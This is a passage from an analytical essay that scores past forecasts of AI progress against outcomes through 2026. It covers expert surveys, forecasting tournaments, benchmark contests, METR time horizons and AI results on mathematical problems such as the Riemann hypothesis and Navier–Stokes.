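| Translate from one bilingual document | 16.6 | Jan 2033 | Kalamang, with more material | Not yet |
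| **Images and video** | | | | |
| Group unfamiliar objects | 7.4 | Oct 2023 | Met by February 2023 | Early |
| Show a scene from a new angle | 11.6 | Jan 2028 | Met by February 2023 | Early |
| Recognise an object from one picture | 9.4 | Oct 2025 | No clean test | Disputed |
| **Creative work and physics** | | | | |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 11.4 | Oct 2027 | First place on a download chart | Not yet |
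| Imitate a named artist | 10.8 | Mar 2027 | Convincing voices, human-written song | Disputed |
| Write a bestseller | 33 | Mid-2049 | None | Not yet |
| Find the laws of a virtual world | 14.8 | Mar 2031 | Equations from data, without experiments | Not yet |

Ten years have passed since the survey, so its fixed-years answers can now be tested. The sum of the probabilities respondents gave for the first ten years is the number of tasks they expected AI to achieve by mid-2026. For the fixed-probabilities answers, the same sum uses linear interpolation between the three dates, and 90% for any task whose last date has passed.

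| Kind of task | Tasks | Early or on time | Late | Disputed | Not yet | Expected, fixed years | Expected, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Language, speech and code | 13 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Images and video | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Creative work and physics | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
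| Total | 29 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 12.7 | 17.7 |

The fixed-years group's forecast total is almost exactly right if none of the disputed tasks count, and the fixed-probabilities group's is about right if nearly all of them do. Either way, the forecasts were wrong about the same kinds of task as Levermore found in 2023. Both groups expected AI to master at least three of the six games, but it has clearly mastered only one. In language, speech and code, the more cautious fixed-years group expected AI to do five or six tasks, and it has done at least eight.

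## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI benchmarks

Seven of the 2016 survey's tasks are still disputed, mostly because no published result settles what their wording requires. Organisers of later forecasting projects avoided much of this problem by asking what score AI would reach on a benchmark by a fixed date. A benchmark is a standard set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Most of these forecasts were too low, although one group's forecasts for 2025 were fairly close.

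Several projects also paid people for accuracy using proper scoring rules, under which forecasters can expect their best score if they state what they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they claim certainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, contrast this approach with the AI Impacts surveys, where payment did not depend on accuracy.

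### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

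By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants gave to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
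| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups gave even lower chances to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the 2025 mathematical olympiad.

Even a good forecaster will sometimes have low figures in this table. If each figure is the probability given to a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50%. The experts' average is 30% and the superforecasters' is 12%. If the three benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have all three figures at 20.1% or lower, as the superforecasters did, less than one time in 100. But better language models raised all three scores, so the result is closer to a single surprise that a calibrated forecaster would have about one time in ten.

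The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from a general doubt about new technology. A survey limited to AI could not have shown this.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. This result is poor evidence that extending a trend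 would have predicted the MATH score, because a single paper in 2022 raised the record from 7% to 50%.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The medians showed some sign of beating the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it could not correct an underestimate of AI that most participants shared.

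The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust, so it compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. This gives little support to Levermore's view that accuracy on narrow forecasts is some guide to accuracy on longer-range ones, though 38 questions are not many for distinguishing skill from luck.

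### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that they had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on the third benchmark, which tests recognition of actions in video, but somewhat slower on the fourth, which tests whether a program can still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

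When the forecasters made their predictions, the record on MATH was 6.9%. They expected it to pass 50% only by 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was surprisingly fast. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

Hypermind's software may partly explain the errors, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result without the limit. He did not think removing the limit would have fixed his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026 using software with no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022.

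The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low only because the paper reporting 50.3% came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the cut-off. One day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high. This is the close-call problem that Zhang and colleagues described.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were slow to account for the new result. The record MATH score was already 50.3% in July, the median date of the first-stage forecasts, but they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. One participant cited Steinhardt's experiment as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The group later raised its forecasts, but its final forecast gave the eventual score only a 9.3% chance.

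Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

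Publishing his reasons let him check whether he had been right by luck. He had expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to raise the MATH score, and both probably did. He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he compared its participants' forecasts with Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024, not with actual results. The final results support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters, since the experts gave higher probabilities to the actual scores on all three benchmarks. A year earlier he had suspected that most researchers would do worse than professional forecasters. He attributed the difference partly to effort, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while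 the tournament's experts had to write down numbers and could win money.

Even when a forecast has a fixed date, people can still argue about its wording. Soon after the 2023 cut-off, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, nearly 15 points above the official record. The forecasts were for a test without calculators, because a program that can try 1,000 possible answers makes many contest problems easy.

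### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Its first report covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts who take part in every survey receive $2,000 a year, and the panel also awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

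The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than sampling all researchers. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for such gaps, their main results hardly changed.

Because the panel keeps the same members, it can show whether individuals change their minds. AI Impacts had mostly different respondents each time, so some of the shifts between its surveys may reflect who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a repeated panel may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters'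 by 0.39.

Some of the LEAP panel's questions have no answer independent of the panel's own judgment. For one, panelists predicted which of three scenarios the panel would say the world most resembled in 2030. Critics commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the institute had presented the result, because predicting what a panel will say differs from predicting what will happen. The institute changed its wording.

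LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the survey of 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

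AI therefore reached the experts' 2030 score about five years early. A reader of the institute's post noted that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve a third of such problems on average would score between 13% and 53% on 95% of random 15-problem sets. The question also counted the best score by any model, which favours lucky results. The forecast was clearly too low for the question as written, but 15 problems are too few to show how much the models had improved.

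### How long a task AI can finish

The panel also forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. The usual curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

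where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's median answers. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours.

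| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the achievement to April. Most respondents therefore did not know that the model had already achieved this when they answered, like the Metaculus members who estimated AlphaGo's chances in December 2015 without knowing that it had already beaten Fan Hui.

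The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to its average pace since 2019. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought the prediction was on track.

Their forecast for 8-hour tasks is harder to explain as an extension of a trend. It implies only 1.2 doublings in four years, from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030. Even at seven months per doubling, Mythos's successors would reach 8 hours in early 2027. Experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or worried that METR would run out of long tasks to test. The second worry is reasonable, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

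How much progress a longer time horizon represents depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The panel's forecasts are all above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with task length.

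The exact figures are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR estimates human working times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Mythos, that gives a range of about 1.3 to 7 hours. Such an error would not affect how the panel's question resolves, because the question uses METR's published figure, but it would mean that an 8-hour horizon could not be read as a day of a programmer's work.

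People who expected fast progress also made low forecasts of time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra describes her January forecast that the time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a few in case progress had sped up. A month later, she thought her forecast was too low. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that coding progress over the previous three to five months was faster than the project's staff had expected, although they were known for predicting rapid change.

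### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best record of forecasts on AI benchmarks comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year, and Cotra placed third. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the respondents were far from typical experts.

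Epoch AI compared respondents' median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result, which should be about 80% if the ranges were well calibrated.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
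| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The result on a fifth benchmark, FrontierMath, was within a percentage point of the forecast. Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly good, which is fair for RE-Bench but a little generous for the rest of the table. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, and later raised that score to 72.6%. Of the forecasts for the four non-mathematical benchmarks in the table, one was almost exact, one was 7 points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low. Respondents' ranges did better than the median forecasts. On average across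 all five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, although only about four in ten respondents gave a range.

Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench had expected labs to avoid reporting high ones, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench partly because they expected labs to work hard on it. In both cases, they were predicting companies' behavior as well as models' abilities.

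Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. They started from an outdated figure, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even if they had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to the true figure, they would have predicted only $22 billion. The yearly revenue rate actually grew almost fivefold in a year. Forecasts for 2026 may also be too low. Todd reports that superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies, however, may turn out too high.

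The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three forecasts are too few to conclude much from.

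AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, one might naively infer that their median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence is on track. The survey gives a reason to doubt this, since respondents who expected it after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a year or two did not show whose long-range view was right.

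AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It will score the answers against the state of affairs at the end of December, so there are no results yet. One question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizons. Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where traders' probabilities imply a median of about four months. That is much shorter than the panel's experts assumed in spring.

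### Which benchmarks people forecast

These projects have produced thousands of individual forecasts but only about a dozen benchmark results, and several of those have a common cause. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together. Adding more forecasters makes the median steadier without adding outcomes to test it against.

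Organisers also pick benchmarks that are worth forecasting, which rules out those on which AI already scores 99% and those on which nobody expects progress for years. AI Digest deliberately chose tasks related to AI research, where progress was fast. Steinhardt's contest had a wider mix, and progress fell short of the forecasts on only one of its four benchmarks, which tested resistance to altered pictures. The finding that forecasters were too cautious therefore applies mainly to language models working on text and code, the same area where the 2016 survey's respondents were too pessimistic.

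Benchmarks can also change after people make their forecasts. The maintainers of OSWorld revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the December score came from a somewhat different test than the one forecasters had seen in January.

Forecasts about tasks without a benchmark avoid these problems, but people can again argue about the wording. One of Cotra's predictions for 2026 was about whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, with ten hours of play. *Hurtling through 2026*, her August review, counts this as clearly not met, based on her own taste and the opinions of two AI models.

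## Forecasts of what AI would do in mathematics

AI has beaten forecasts by far more in mathematics than in games, language or robotics. Of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents gave the longest median waits to the two mathematical ones, 33.8 years for a student contest and 43.4 for original research. AI reached the contest standard in less than ten years. Grace and colleagues report that the longest median waits among the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey were 27 years for solving long-standing mathematical problems, 22 for proving publishable theorems and 17 for wiring a new house.

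The survey's example of a long-standing problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved two more and half of another.

### Contests for students

The Putnam competition is a six-hour exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with 12 problems worth ten points each. A typical entrant scores only a few points. The 2016 survey asked when AI would do as well as the best human entrants. According to Grace and colleagues, 45 people answered, and their aggregate median forecast was early 2050.

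In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human contestant that year. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the model used a lot of computing time and the solutions had been online for months. The next competition, on 6 December 2025, had new problems, so no solutions were online beforehand. AxiomProver, a program from the start-up Axiom, produced computer-checked solutions to eight problems before the exam ended and to the other four later. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, ten short of the best human score in 2024.

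The survey question was only whether a leading lab could match the best entrants, with no mention of a time limit. By that standard, AI reached the milestone by the end of 2025 at the latest, about 24 years early. A forecaster with a median of 33.8 years, who gave the milestone the same chance of being reached in each year it had not yet been reached, would have put about 18% on its happening so soon. A strict judge could still say that AI had not yet matched the best entrants under exam conditions.

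The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, so winning gold is easier than matching the best contestants. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Their squared errors were 0.84 and 0.95, respectively.

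Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had published their own probabilities for an AI gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, gave at least 16%, while Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave less than 8%. People often call this a bet, and Yudkowsky won it, but his squared error was still about 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how AI develops. He gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should double the odds that a neutral observer gives to his view over Christiano's.

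Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at one of the contests up to 2025. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, all the models failed on the sixth problem in 2025, so this did not happen in time. At the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, several AI systems scored a perfect 42.

### FrontierMath

Contest problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours. The problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, are closer to research. They come in four tiers, and Tier 4 is much harder than the rest.

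In 2025, 23% of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The institute described saturation as the ability to solve, without help, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

In December 2025, the best AI scores on FrontierMath were 40.7% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 18.8% on Tier 4. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 in September 2026 and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

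The panel's forecast was about the whole benchmark, while Epoch AI's announcement was about its hardest tier. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should also solve typical easier ones, so by the institute's explanation AI met the standard more than four years before the deadline. A faulty problem in the lower tiers could still keep a model's score there below 100%, but that would be weak evidence about its ability.

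### Forecasts about unsolved problems

In the 2016 survey, 31 respondents forecast when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, including thinking of the theorems to prove. Their median forecast was late 2059. By 2023 the median for publishable theorems had moved to late 2045, and respondents forecast that AI would solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems in late 2050.

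The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about an easier milestone, the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports on a survey run from 18 August to 15 September 2025, gives median expert answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 277 experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

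Many of those who gave high probabilities cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was still "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. OpenAI, a rival of Google DeepMind, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 15 months after the president's remark and about 20 months after Hassabis's, which was about two months after the end of the period he had given.

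Experts who gave low probabilities also argued that olympiad problems are a poor guide to research, because students can solve them in an afternoon with known techniques. Some thought that language models could not produce the new concepts a Millennium problem would require and that AI would need an entirely different design. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

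Another reason for low forecasts was the delay before a solution is officially recognised. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who also predicted the spread of driverless cars, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he took "solved" to mean recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 forecast was about twice the panel's median, mostly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. He warned that a poorly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

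Members of prediction sites were somewhat more optimistic about AI. In November 2025, 230 Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). The site's median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031. A small Manifold market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance that AI would first do so between 2025 and 2029. In January 2025, 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance of an AI solution before July of that year, and there was none.

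### What AI proved in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, open for 80 years | An OpenAI model |
| 8 September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| October | 706 results released together | OpenAI's models |
| October | A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | AI |
| 26 October | Existence half of the Yang–Mills problem | OpenAI's AI |
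| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Claude |
| 20 November | A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked on it for 88 hours, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts on the subject. The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, at least ten times the prize, which OpenAI said it would not seek.

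To solve the Yang–Mills prize problem, mathematicians must show that the quantum theory describing the carriers of the strong nuclear force is well defined in four dimensions, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's computer-checked proof settled the first part. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relied. The mass gap was still open in late November, so this result would not satisfy a forecast about solving a whole prize problem.

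The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below n by treating each number x as having a 1/ln x chance of being prime. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the hypothesis as the claim that this estimate is never off by much more than √n. For primes below a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion, which is off by only about 38,000.

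The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In October, AI proved that none of them is more than 3/8 away from the line, and human experts then worked through the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. The October result limits the error in estimating that number to roughly 10^88, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^50. Aaronson thought the weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

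Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A long proof by AI may contain a wrong step, or its code may prove something other than the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed both concerns. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the statement in Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. One of them took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

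### Dates for the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2025, a Metaculus question with 21 forecasters had a median date of December 2059 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The site's forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and was about 2035 just before the proof was announced (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof came about 33 years earlier than the November 2025 forecast and about nine years earlier than the final one.

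Mowshowitz pointed out that it is slightly unfair to treat such figures as people's current opinions, because many forecasters rarely update their answers. Suppose 15 people answer a question and nine of them leave their answer at 2050 for a year. If the other six move to 2030, the median stays at 2050, even if the nine would also say 2030 if asked. Mowshowitz thought the forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

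Other evidence supports him, because people who gave fresh forecasts were also far off. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that a proof with AI's help would come in 2050. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Slow updating cannot explain Tao's recent guess or the low odds on prediction markets, where traders can profit from correcting an old price.

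Few public signs had suggested that a proof was close. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Aaronson recalls that at dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

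Claude's forecast was even worse than the human ones. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%. If that rate held, the median wait for a proof would be about 150 years. Claude later said its largest mistake was failing to consider that Wildeford might be asking because a proof had already appeared.

Opinion then swung sharply, as it had after AlphaGo's first two wins against Lee Sedol. Within a week of the proof, traders' estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

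### How each wording resolves

| Wording | Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Early 2050 (2016 survey) | Met by December 2025 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Met in July 2025 |
| Saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 23% of panel experts expected it | Met in September 2026 |
| Solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium one | Late 2050 (2023 survey) | Met in September 2026 |
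| "Solve or substantially assist" with a Millennium problem | 60% by 2040 (panel experts) | Met in substance, without Clay's recognition |
| Solve one "operating independently" and publish in a journal | December 2035 (Metaculus) | Not met |
| Prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", including generating them | Late 2059 (2016 survey) | Disputed |

The 2023 survey's question about long-standing problems is the easiest to settle because it asked only when the task would be feasible, which doesn't depend on a prize or a journal article. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution met that standard about three years after the survey and 24 years before the median date. Even if the question required more than one solved problem, the solution of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later would have met it.

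"Assist" requires less than "solve", but the panel's definition is strict. Five mathematicians who specialise in the field would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. There is a strong case that the Riemann proof qualifies. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the work towards a promising combination of ideas and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with the suggestion he expects to astonish other mathematicians most.

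The condition about what people could have done without AI is harder to judge. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. His draft is more than 900 pages long, and he says it still has problems. If he repairs it, someone could argue that the hypothesis would soon have been settled without AI. However, his approach differs from Claude's, and the definition concerns the AI-assisted part of the solution rather than the result.

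The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules could also make the panel's early forecasts look better than they were. No solution from 2026 can complete the two-year wait by the end of 2027. If the question follows the rules as Mayland read them, the 10% forecast for 2027 will therefore score well even though AI solved a problem in 2026. The institute could recognise a 2026 solution by 2030, but it took more than seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes that long again, the panel's 20% forecast for 2030 will also look accurate. The 60% forecast for 2040 allows much more time for recognition.

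Unlike the panel, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish its proof. The Riemann proof does not meet the independence requirement because Alpöge chose the direction of the work. The Navier–Stokes solution comes closer because the mathematicians involved only coordinated the agents, though a strict judge might say that even this was too much help.

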